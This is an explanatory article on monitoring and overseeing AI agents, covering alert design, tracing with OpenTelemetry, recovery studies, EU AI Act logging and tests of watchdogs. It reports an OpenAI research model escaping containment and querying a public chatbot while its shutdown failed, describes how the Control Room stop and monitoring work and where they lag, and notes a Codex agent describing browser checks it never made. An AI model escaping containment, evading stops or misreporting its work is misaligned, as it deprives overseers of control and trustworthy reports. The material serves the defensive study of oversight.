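People may notice a problem and still not stop the agent. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said their organization had not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem, and the security team sees what looks like an attack. Each team may leave the agent running because it assumes the other has the authority to stop it.

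### The nine-hour gateway outage

The gateway that carried messages between Wu's assistant and its owner once went down for nine hours. The system had three alarms for this, and each failed for a different reason:

- A filter for quiet hours muted both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies.
- A keepalive program, which checks that a service is still running, wrote a warning to the log but alerted nobody.
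- The restart script mentioned earlier reported success without a health check.

Wu concluded that an alert must not depend on the component it reports on. A message about a broken gateway cannot travel through that gateway, so the assistant now sends such alerts by a second route.

The rule has to cover everything the alert passes through. The assistant already had a separate channel for emergencies, but that channel shared a filter with the ordinary one, so one setting silenced both. Other shared parts can also block alerts. An alarm program running on the same computer as the agent can't report that the computer has lost power, and an emailed alert won't arrive if the failure is an expired password for the mail account.

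Independence would not have repaired the other two alarms, which needed an instruction to tell a person and a test of the gateway's health.

### Too many alerts

Quiet hours exist because people who receive many unimportant alerts begin to ignore them, respond late or turn them off, a problem called alert fatigue.

Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue for longer than software companies have. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and audible alarms sounded 187 times per bed per day. The researchers checked more than 12,000 alarms that signaled an irregular heart rhythm and found that about 89% were false.

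Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if real failures are rare. Suppose one of the agent's 1,560 actions is harmful, and a monitor always catches harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The owner would receive about 17 alerts in 13 hours, only one of them real. After opening ten false alerts, the owner may stop checking them and miss the real one.

Sorting alerts by urgency is a better first step than raising the monitor's threshold, which would reduce the false alerts but might also remove the real one. A job that needs attention tomorrow can go into a morning summary. An emergency channel can bypass quiet hours and wake the person only for a failure that will get worse overnight and that they can do something about.

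### People who watch and interrupt

Users can supervise an agent by approving each action in advance or by watching it work and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move toward the second method with experience. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

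More interruptions could mean that experienced users are better at spotting trouble, that they give the agent harder tasks, or that they now have to stop actions they would earlier have refused to approve. The rates don't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. A user can interrupt only when something looks wrong, and the silent failures described so far often look like normal progress.

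Research on aircraft and industrial plants explains why people struggle to supervise automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to monitor it and take over when it fails. Earlier experiments had shown that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also lose skill at work they no longer do by hand, although they need that skill most when they take over.

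Bainbridge also described how an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. She therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually.

In 1985, one of the four engines on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power, which pulled the aircraft to one side. The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel further and further the other way. The crew knew about the engine but were concentrating on the falling airspeed and did not realize how little control the autopilot had left. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

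In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback, rather than automation itself, was at fault in the incident. A human copilot who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have mentioned it, but the autopilot did not report it.

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods published research on how airline pilots used flight computers with many modes, or settings that change how the computer responds. They found that even experienced pilots sometimes lost track of the active mode, partly because the computer could change modes without a direct command. The aircraft then did something the pilots had not expected, which the researchers called an automation surprise.

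Agent software has close equivalents. A component of Wu's assistant switched to a mode without its filter and didn't notify the owner. An agent that reports success after 20 attempts to reach a failing database resembles the autopilot, because its report gives no sign that the database may soon be unreachable. A line such as "Saved after 20 attempts; usually 1" would provide the missing feedback.

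The comparison with pilots is imperfect, because pilots have extensive training and may have only seconds to respond, whereas an agent's owner may have no training but can often stop the agent without immediate danger. Staying attentive is probably harder for the owner, however, since a run can last for days and the owner usually has other work.

### Whether to wait for the agent to recover

Someone who notices an error still has to decide whether to intervene, since the agent may repair it on its own. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs on websites, in documents and spreadsheets, and across several desktop applications. Two models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every label.

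In one example, an agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed the airport code there at the next step, recognized the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The share was 55% in the desktop tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48. At 30 seconds per step, a two-step recovery takes one minute, so agents would recover from many errors before a person had read the alert.

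Interrupting an agent can also remove information it would have used later. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 48% of errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent learns a repair during the first recovery that it can reuse. Some types of error may also just be easy to repair, so an agent that repairs one would be likely to repair the next.

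Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% in which they recovered from only some, and 21% in which they recovered from none. An owner who sees an agent fix one problem therefore has little reason to assume the whole job will succeed.

The researchers also built a predictor, ReCoF, to estimate at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. It combines a language model's assessment with patterns from earlier runs, using the task and at most the last five steps. The table shows its performance on 238 desktop errors that it had not seen before, next to each agent's overall recovery rate:

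| Model running the agent | Errors the agent recovered from | Lasting errors the predictor caught | Predictor's warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 59% | 71% |

ReCoF did better than simply asking the same language model, which caught 44% to 57% of the lasting errors. But an owner who relied on ReCoF to decide when to interrupt would still miss 25% to 41% of the lasting errors, and about three in ten interruptions would be unnecessary. The researchers did not carry out any interventions, so the study doesn't show whether interrupting at the predicted moments would have led to more completed tasks.

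The probability of recovery is also only part of the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the agent recovers, *L* the loss if it does not, and *C* the cost of an interruption. If an interruption always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

At the desktop recovery rate of 55%, a five-minute interruption is worthwhile if the error would take an hour to repair, because the expected repair time without it is 0.45 × 60 = 27 minutes. It is not worthwhile if the repair would take only five minutes. Errors that could trigger a payment or a deletion need a different calculation, because the agent may recover and complete the task without undoing the harm. For example, the agent can send the correct email after a wrong one, but the first recipient has still read the wrong one.

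The case for waiting depends on someone noticing the error. In ReInBench, annotators found the errors afterwards by reading complete runs. A live system needs a detector, and its mistakes add to the predictor's. If the detector caught 60% of lasting errors and the predictor classified 70% of those as lasting, the owner would learn of only 42% of the errors that needed intervention.

Silent failures probably also have a lower recovery rate than the errors in this study. In 553 of the 725 recoveries, the agent visibly recognized the problem, often because something unexpected appeared on the screen. A wrong but plausible number gives the agent no such signal. Agents on ToolMaze also recovered far less often when a tool failed without an error message.

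Giving the agent a few steps to recover and then checking again is a sensible policy for a known, reversible error. The log should record the error even if the agent recovers, because repeated recoveries may be the only sign of a worsening fault.

### A stop that came too late

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline gained internet access while working on an information-search task. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent had sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI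 stopped running its most capable models while it improved its safeguards.

Detection and notification were quick in this case, and almost 90% of the delay came afterwards. An acknowledgement shows only that someone saw the alert, so a person who expects an automatic shutdown needs a second message confirming whether the agent has stopped.

### Speed of stopping and speed of noticing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement, describes monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with model alignment, sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, and measures that block actions. The company can now also stop its research jobs through a central system, which, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

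凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the stop works:

1. A monitoring model inspects the reasoning and actions of the model under test.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
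4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to remove, comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that can be slightly out of date. The system is fail-closed, so if Control Room breaks or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until service returns. This protects against a failed shutdown, but it also interrupts healthy jobs.

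Cutting off a model's output prevents it from choosing new actions, but does not by itself end a command that is already running. The harness may also need to stop the processes the agent has started, since a child process can keep running after a timeout, as one did in Codex.

The 35 seconds begin with the decision to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice the failure. The difference is large for an agent that acts every 30 seconds:

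| Case | Time before the stop begins | Time to stop | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September incident | 18 minutes | 2.5 hours | 336 |
| The same incident with a 35-second stop | 18 minutes | 35 seconds | 37 |
| A 13-hour silent failure with a 35-second stop | 13 hours | 35 seconds | 1,561 |

The action counts are illustrative because the real agents did not act at this fixed rate. A faster stop would have removed most of the delay in the September incident, but almost none of the delay in a failure that nobody notices for 13 hours.

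The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that window. This default keeps a run from continuing at night just because nobody answers. However, a false alert also stops useful work if staff fail to clear it.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Few owners of a personal assistant would pay for that much supervision, and it could still miss a silent failure, such as a revenue total calculated from only half the rows.

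## What should be logged and traced?

Nobody can repeat an agent's run exactly, so an investigator depends on what the software recorded at the time. Most current proposals build on traces and add details such as tool arguments and original error messages.

### A worked trace

Suppose the shop's nightly agent has to save orders 512 and 513. The database rejects order 512 because too many programs are connected to it, and the agent tries again. A trace of this run could look like this:

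```
trace 4c1e
a1  invoke_agent order-filer    02:14:00.0  6.6 s  ok
├─ b1  chat model-x             02:14:00.0  2.0 s  ok     requests k1 and k2
├─ c1  execute_tool save_order  02:14:02.0  0.5 s  ERROR  k1, order 512
│  └─ d1  POST /orders          02:14:02.1  0.4 s  ERROR  503
├─ c2  execute_tool save_order  02:14:02.0  0.3 s  ok     k2, order 513
│  └─ d2  POST /orders          02:14:02.1  0.2 s  ok     200
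├─ b2  chat model-x             02:14:02.5  1.8 s  ok     requests k3
├─ c3  execute_tool save_order  02:14:04.3  0.4 s  ok     k3, order 512, retry of k1
│  └─ d3  POST /orders          02:14:04.4  0.3 s  ok     200
└─ b3  chat model-x             02:14:04.7  1.9 s  ok     final message
```

Each line shows a span's identifier, name, start time, duration and status. The branches show which span started which. The agent's span contains three model calls and three tool calls, and each tool call contains the web request it sent. The codes k1 to k3 identify the model's requests for tools. Real identifiers are longer, with 32 characters for a trace and 16 for a span.

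The full record of the failed tool call holds more detail:

```
trace_id                    4c1e
span_id                     c1
parent_span_id              a1
gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name            save_order
gen_ai.tool.call.id         k1
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  {"order": 512}
error.type                  503
error.message               "database connection limit reached"
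```

A plain log of the same run might contain only this:

```
02:14:02  INFO  save_order started
02:14:02  INFO  save_order started
02:14:02  INFO  order saved
02:14:02  WARN  save failed
02:14:04  INFO  save_order started
02:14:04  INFO  order saved
```

| Question | Plain log | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Which order failed? | Unclear | 512 |
| Why did it fail? | "save failed" | The database had reached its connection limit |
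| Did anything retry that order? | There was a third attempt, for an unknown order | Yes, c3 |
| Did the model or the harness decide to retry? | Unclear | The model, which requested k3 after the error |
| Where did the time go? | Unclear | 5.7 of the 6.6 seconds went to model calls |
| Does the database hold exactly one copy of order 512? | Unclear | Unclear |

A programmer could answer most of these questions by writing the order number and a run identifier into every log line. Tracing software maintains the links between steps, so those links depend less on what the programmer thought to log. Answering the last question requires checking the database, because the trace would look the same if the server had stored the order before returning the 503 and the retry had stored it again.

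Nested spans also let an operator look for swallowed exceptions by searching for successful tool calls that contain a failed request. Some matches will be harmless, since a tool may retry a request internally and succeed.

Documentation from the observability company Honeycomb recommends passing a failed tool call's error status up to its parent span. In this case, that would mark the whole run as failed even though the retry worked. Recording the number of failed and recovered calls on the agent's span would keep the problem visible without raising a false alarm.

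OpenTelemetry normally exports a span only when it ends. The span for a week-long agent run would therefore be missing from the trace until the run ended, and a crash could lose it altogether. Writing a separate event when each step starts avoids this, because a step that hangs then leaves a start event with no matching end event.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Tracing tools can work together only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions define such names, and the fields beginning with `gen_ai` in the worked trace follow them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent, and a companion page covers calls to the model. The main span types are:

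| Operation | What the span records |
|---|---|
| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent |
| `invoke_workflow` | One run of a predefined sequence of steps |
| `chat`, `text_completion`, `generate_content` | A call to a model |
| `retrieval` | A search for material, for example in a document store |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call |

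An agent span must record the operation and the model's provider. It should also include the agent's name, the requested model and a conversation identifier when these are available. The conventions recommend recording the number of tokens, the model that answered and the reason it stopped. Recording the answering model separately is useful because a request for a general model name may go to a specific dated version.

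If the operation fails, the span must include `error.type`, a short category such as `timeout` or `500`. This category alone may not show the cause of the failure, just as Wu's digest alert showed a 502 but not the exhausted quota. Honeycomb recommends also recording the error message and the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the error occurred.

The software records the text that the model reads and writes only if someone turns this recording on. That text includes the standing instructions, the chat history, the model's replies and the tool definitions. Tool arguments and results also need permission under the operator's privacy policy, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026).

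An operator can leave the content out, store it on the span, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. Storing content on the span is convenient, but anyone with access to the trace can read it. Separate storage can have its own access rules and deletion dates, and the conventions recommend it for sensitive data or large volumes.

The default protects privacy but makes diagnosis harder, because the missing content may identify the faulty step, as in Zhu and Pu's experiment. An operator who turns on content logging only after a failure has to wait for the failure to happen again.

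The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 with the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Names can still change. An earlier version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, for example, and a dashboard that searches for the old name may show no data. To avoid sudden changes, OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep their old format by default, so two tools in one system may use different names. Still, even an unfinished standard has an advantage over a company's own names. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) notes that a company's own names tie an operator to that company's product, because switching means adding the tracing code again.

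### AgentTrace

An existing agent produces none of these spans until someone adds code to record them. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, present a Python package that does this without changes to the agent's own code. It divides the record into three "surfaces":

- The operational surface records the agent's function calls, with their arguments, results and durations.
- The cognitive surface records prompts, replies and any reasoning text that the model returns.
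- The contextual surface records exchanges with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files.

For the operational surface, AgentTrace replaces each public function of the agent with a wrapper. In simplified form, it works like this:

```python
def traced(function):
    def wrapper(*args):
        record("start", function.__name__, summary(args))
        try:
            result = function(*args)
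        except Exception as err:
            record("error", function.__name__, repr(err))
            raise
        record("complete", function.__name__, summary(result))
        return result
    return wrapper
```

After recording an exception, the wrapper uses `raise` to pass it on, so the wrapper does not itself hide errors. It also records the start of each call before running it. AgentTrace writes these events to a local file as well as to OpenTelemetry, and the local file remains if the connection to the tracing server fails.

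The wrapper around the faulty `save_order` would record "complete", because the function swallows its own exception. The contextual surface could still record the 503 response to the web request. Since the two surfaces share a trace identifier, an investigator could match the records and find the contradiction.

AgentTrace's design is sensible, but AlSayyad and colleagues don't test whether its records help anyone detect or diagnose a failure. They also describe its overhead as low but report no measurements of it.

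### Tracing with fault injection

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that combines tracing with deliberate faults. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool time out or return malformed output, and simulate a rate limit from the model's provider. It marks the affected span as faulty, so a developer can run a task with and without the fault and compare the two traces.

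The evaluation tested only delays. The researchers ran 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay in a message from the planning agent to the coding agent. They measured "amplification":

amplification = extra running time / injected delay

A value of 1 means that a one-second delay made the run one second longer. They tested a two-agent demonstration and ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents design, write and test software:

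| System | Delayed step | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Demonstration | Message | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small delay can cascade through a system with many messages, but the ChatDev figures are weak evidence for this. The means are far above the medians, so a few very slow runs probably account for much of the effect. Some of the extra time may also be ordinary variation, because a delay alone doesn't change the text that the next model call receives. Agents can hold a longer or shorter conversation each time they attempt a task, and the paper does not report how much the running time varied without a fault.

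The experiment shows that the tool can inject a fault and record its timing. The experiment does not measure whether people find faults faster with these traces, and developers still have to compare the traces by hand. The built-in tool faults don't include a well-formed but wrong result, which agents are especially likely to miss.

### Joining traces across agents

When several agents share a job, each may keep its own log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents do this. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent that the request reached.

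Passing the trace's identifiers along with the work makes the connection direct:

1. The sending agent opens a span for its message.
2. It adds the identifiers of the trace and of that span to the message.
3. The receiving agent opens its own span in the same trace, with the sender's span as the parent.
4. Both agents send their spans to one store, which assembles them into a single tree.

The W3C Trace Context standard defines a common format for these identifiers. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol use it to place the tool server's span under the agent's. Without it, the agent and the server produce two unconnected traces, according to Greptime.

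llmmas-otel also records a hash of each message, a short code calculated from the text. If the hashes at the sender and the receiver differ, the message changed on the way. The comparison does not require anyone to store the full text.

Every component has to pass the identifiers on, because the trace splits if even one drops them. The link can also break when work passes through a file. In the incident that produced the invented "platform crisis", one step saved error messages in a cache and a later model call read them as notes. If the trace identifier had been saved with each cached entry, Wu could have traced the false digest to the failed request that produced the error.

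### Recording at the operating-system level

The harness can record only what passes through it. If the agent runs a script, the trace may contain a single tool call even if the script changes hundreds of files and contacts several servers. The operating system handles all of those actions and can record them independently of the harness.

On Linux, this usually involves eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, or kernel. OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation, which reached version 1.0.0 on October 30, 2026, captures spans from running programs and the network layer without changes to the programs' source code, according to OpenTelemetry. AlSayyad and colleagues describe another tool, AgentSight, that matches the prompts sent to a model with kernel events.

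Such a record is most useful when the agent's account may be wrong. In the Gemini CLI file loss, the agent inferred that the command to create a folder had "likely failed silently". A record of the computer's file operations would have shown whether the folder ever existed and where each file went. In the Codex case where a command timed out but its child process kept a pipe open, a list of running processes would have identified the cause. In Wu's 60-day backup failure, the macOS audit log did supply the explanation.

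System-level records rarely explain why a program acted. They can show that it deleted a file, but not whether the user had asked for that. They also can't show that a value was wrong if it arrived through a normal connection. An investigator often needs both the system's records to establish what happened and the agent's trace to connect it to a request.

### Signals to watch during a run

Nobody can read every trace while agents are running. A practitioner's post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends a few signals to watch. The recommendations are based on one team's experience and are not a CNCF standard, and the post reports no measured results.

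The post treats cost as the best early warning. It recommends an alert when a session costs several times that agent's recent average. Loops become expensive quickly because the model usually receives the whole context again at each step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the total number of input tokens after *n* steps is:

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, 20 steps use 210,000 input tokens and 40 steps use 820,000, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the total. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but a long loop can still be expensive.

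An unusually low cost can be as informative as a high one. An alert for low cost could have caught the rejected model calls in IBM's test harness, which an alert for high cost would have missed.

Another signal is the same tool call repeated several times in a row. CNCF's post recommends blocking such calls automatically, since a fast loop can use up its budget before a person responds to an alert. This rule would miss some of the loops described earlier. The Gemini-CLI agent, for example, reread the file between failed edits, so the edits were not consecutive. Counting repeated errors over a longer window, such as the last 20 steps, would work better in that case. The blocking rule also needs exceptions for legitimate repetition, such as retrying after a rate limit or checking whether a long test has finished.

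The post also recommends tracking how long agents wait for approval. An agent that needs permission at midnight may do nothing until morning while its process looks healthy. If the software measures the delay only when somebody answers, unanswered requests never enter the statistics, so it is better to display the age of the oldest one.

The team behind the post also runs software that reviews finished traces and flags loops, high costs and tool errors for people to examine, but a silent failure may have none of these. If people also reviewed a few randomly chosen runs, they might find failures that no rule covers, as Wu did by reading the assistant's output every week.

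### Testing the proposals on earlier failures

A detailed trace would have helped with many of the incidents in the previous sections, but seldom would it have been enough alone:

| Failure | What the trace could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's harness continued after every model request failed | One model call per task, each with HTTP 400 | An alert |
| The digest alert contained only "502" | The provider's message about the quota | A useful message to the owner |
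| Codex described browser checks it never made | No tool calls to a browser | A comparison of the final message with the tool calls |
| The agent totaled only half of the revenue records | A successful call and the rows it returned | The number of rows that should have come back |
| A gateway mixed up conversations | Missing or foreign turns in the model's input, if content recording was on | A check of the history |
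| Wu's gateway removed entire replies | The code word that the model wrote | What reached the owner |

As the revenue example shows, the status "ok" means only that an operation ended without reporting an error. Finding a wrong result requires a separate check, such as the consistency tests in SilentGuard. OpenTelemetry has a standard event for recording an evaluation's result, but as Wang points out, OpenTelemetry does not run the evaluation.

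A trace with no browser calls suggests that the agent invented its checks, but only if the tracing software would have recorded such calls. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) warns that an empty dashboard is ambiguous in the same way.

Spans also don't show why the model acted. In the worked trace, b2 shows that the model requested a retry after receiving the error, but not whether the error message, the standing instructions or a habit from training led to that choice. AgentTrace can save reasoning text when a provider returns it, but that text may be only a summary, as with Claude Code. Even the full text may not reflect what determined the action. Changing one part of the recorded context and running the step again is a better test of what influenced the model.

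### Storage, privacy and sampling

Full content takes far more space than statuses and times. If the context grows by 1,000 tokens per step and the trace stores the whole input each time, a 200-step run stores about 20 million tokens, or roughly 80 megabytes of English text. Storing each new message once and referring to it in later steps would take less than one megabyte. The difference matters for an operator with thousands of runs a day.

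Repeated storage also creates more copies of secrets. If an agent reads a settings file containing a password, the password enters the context, and the trace may save it again with every later model call. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data and suggests that tracing tools offer ways to filter or shorten them.

Traces can contain secrets even when prompts are left out. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a Java program with a password in the command. Although nobody had chosen to log the password, OpenTelemetry's Java software copied the whole command into the information attached to every span, and the bank sent those spans to an outside observability company.

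Operators can remove secrets from telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that processes the data before forwarding it. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), the Collector's components for filtering and transforming data now ignore errors by default instead of passing them on. Operators who use them to remove passwords should check that a broken rule doesn't let the original text through.

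Systems usually save space by sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. If a system keeps a random 5% of traces, it has a 5% chance of keeping the trace of a particular failed run. If the same failure occurs once a night for 60 nights, the chance of keeping at least one example is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Random sampling can therefore be adequate for recurring faults, but it loses most failures that happen once.

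Tail sampling selects which traces to keep after a run ends, using rules such as keeping every run with an error or an unusual duration. This works well for explicit errors, but a silent failure may look like an ordinary success and be no more likely to be kept. Long runs are also a practical problem because the sampler has to hold their spans in memory until they end. Datadog notes that any change to the Collector's configuration restarts all its components, which makes a tail sampler lose the spans it has accumulated. The Collector project has accepted a proposal to restart only the affected parts.

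Sending traces can also slow the agent. CNCF's post recommends collecting spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that if the tracing server is unreachable, the agent loses some records but keeps running. That is reasonable for routine spans, but a crash can erase the last batch, which may show what caused it. For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, writing a local record before the action is worth the short delay.

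How long an operator keeps records should depend on how long failures can go unnoticed. With a 30-day limit, records from the first half of Wu's backup failure would have been deleted by the time he found the cause. A practical compromise is to delete prompts and replies sooner than statuses, times and errors, although the remaining records may not be enough to explain an old failure.

### Record-keeping and oversight under the EU AI Act

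The EU's AI Act will make logging a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may pose a risk, and support monitoring of the system in use. Other articles require companies that provide or use these systems to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

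Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, they must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much
- interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

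A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A personal assistant or coding agent does not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants generally does.

Article 12 does not list the fields a log must contain, except for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't specifically require tool arguments, original error messages or the text a model received, so a company has to decide how much of this its system should log. A log that nobody reads is a poor basis for complying with Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice a malfunction and act on it while the system is running.

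## How can operators tell that their monitoring works?

If an operator gets no alerts overnight, the agent may be healthy or the alarm may have stopped working. To find out, the operator has to test the alarm, or arrange for a regular signal and notice when it stops.

### Checks that could not fail

Wu's assistant runs a daily audit made up of hundreds of small checks. A configuration file stores the code of each check, and the audit program reads the code from there and runs it. For 67 checks, the file stored the code under a different field name from the one the program looked for. In outline, this happened:

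```python
code = check.get("code", "")  # 67 checks used another field name
exec(code)                    # runs an empty string
results.append("pass")
```

When `get` finds no field called "code", it returns an empty string. Python runs an empty string without raising an error, so the 67 checks passed for months without testing anything. They were about 8% of the 827 checks in the system by June 2026.

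The same audit left crashed checks out of its summary. A safer summary would report success only if the number of passes equaled the number of checks that should have run. This rule would expose a crashed check but not an empty check, which counts as a pass.

Some other checks searched the project's code for a required line. They found it in their own source code, where it appeared as the search term, so they would have passed even if the line was missing everywhere else.

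### Sabotage validation

The 67 empty checks came to light when Wu added a new check and deliberately broke the thing it was supposed to guard. The check still passed. Wu calls this procedure sabotage validation and requires it for every new guard:

1. Introduce the fault that the guard should detect.
2. Run the guard and confirm that the alarm fires.
3. Remove the fault.

For the shop's nightly agent, an operator could set a test copy of the database to return a 503 error, then check that the alert about the missing order reaches the owner's phone. Testing only the code that detects the 503 would miss problems later in the route, such as a quiet-hours filter that might remove the alert.

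Agents need to be tested with other faults as well as outages. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes software that can delay or corrupt a tool's response, override a safety check's verdict, or send a delegated task to the wrong agent. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) requires the system not only to detect the injected fault but also to respond appropriately and still produce output that meets its requirements.

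The test also has to take place where the agent runs. Wu tested a fix only on the development machine, and it shipped broken twice in one day. Anthropic's engineers missed a Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning, even when they tested the version that customers used, because an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the bug also came from one of three unrelated changes that affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not match one another.

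### The dead watchdog and its heartbeat

A watchdog is a program that checks whether other programs are working. Wu's watchdog was a script that exited on any error, and it used a text-processing command that, on a Mac, fails when it reaches a malformed character. One such character stopped the watchdog, and it stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

One remedy is for the watchdog to send an alarm when it hits an error, but this can fail too. In the old version of the command shell that comes with macOS, errors inside functions don't trigger such an alarm unless the programmer sets an extra option. This kept the alarm in one of Wu's watchdogs from going off. A program also can't report its own failure if it never starts.

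Wu therefore added a heartbeat, a file that the watchdog updates regularly and whose age an independent job checks. A simple version looks like this:

```bash
# last line of the hourly watchdog
touch watchdog.ok

# separate job, every ten minutes
find watchdog.ok -mmin -120 | grep -q . || alert "watchdog silent"
```

The watchdog updates the file only if it reaches its last line of code. The separate job sends an alert if the file is missing or at least two hours old. The owner would therefore learn of a watchdog that has stopped running about two hours after its last update, instead of after a week.

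The job that checks the heartbeat can also fail, but the owner loses protection only while both that job and the program sending the heartbeat are broken. If each is broken 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are broken 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. They will fail together more often if they share a computer or a route for alerts.

Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes how users of the monitoring software Prometheus can test the whole alerting route. One alert is always firing, and an outside service notifies the operator if it stops arriving. A bad password, a firewall, a wrong address or a crash can all stop it. An operator without such a service could have the assistant send a short message every morning, but people are less reliable than software at noticing when a routine message is missing.

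### Progress assertions

A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that it is doing anything useful. The audit with 67 empty checks could have produced an uninterrupted heartbeat. A progress assertion is a rule that stops a run or raises an alarm if the program has not done a minimum amount of work. The IBM team's minimum number of model calls per task, described earlier, is one example.

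Another of the team's rules detects lessons that are lost or double-counted when the software merges similar lessons into one guideline. The software records how many lessons each guideline replaces. In one case, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, so the 191 counts had to add up to 290. Jayaram and colleagues automated this test after an earlier version dropped the counts and another counted some lessons twice.

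Raising the threshold for a progress assertion catches more failed runs but can also cause more false alarms. One of IBM's agents averaged 18.4 model calls per task, so a minimum of two calls would rarely cause a false alarm but would miss a run that broke down after five. A minimum of ten would catch that run but might also flag easy tasks that the agent finished quickly. Neither threshold would show whether the work was correct.

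### Comparing declared jobs with running jobs

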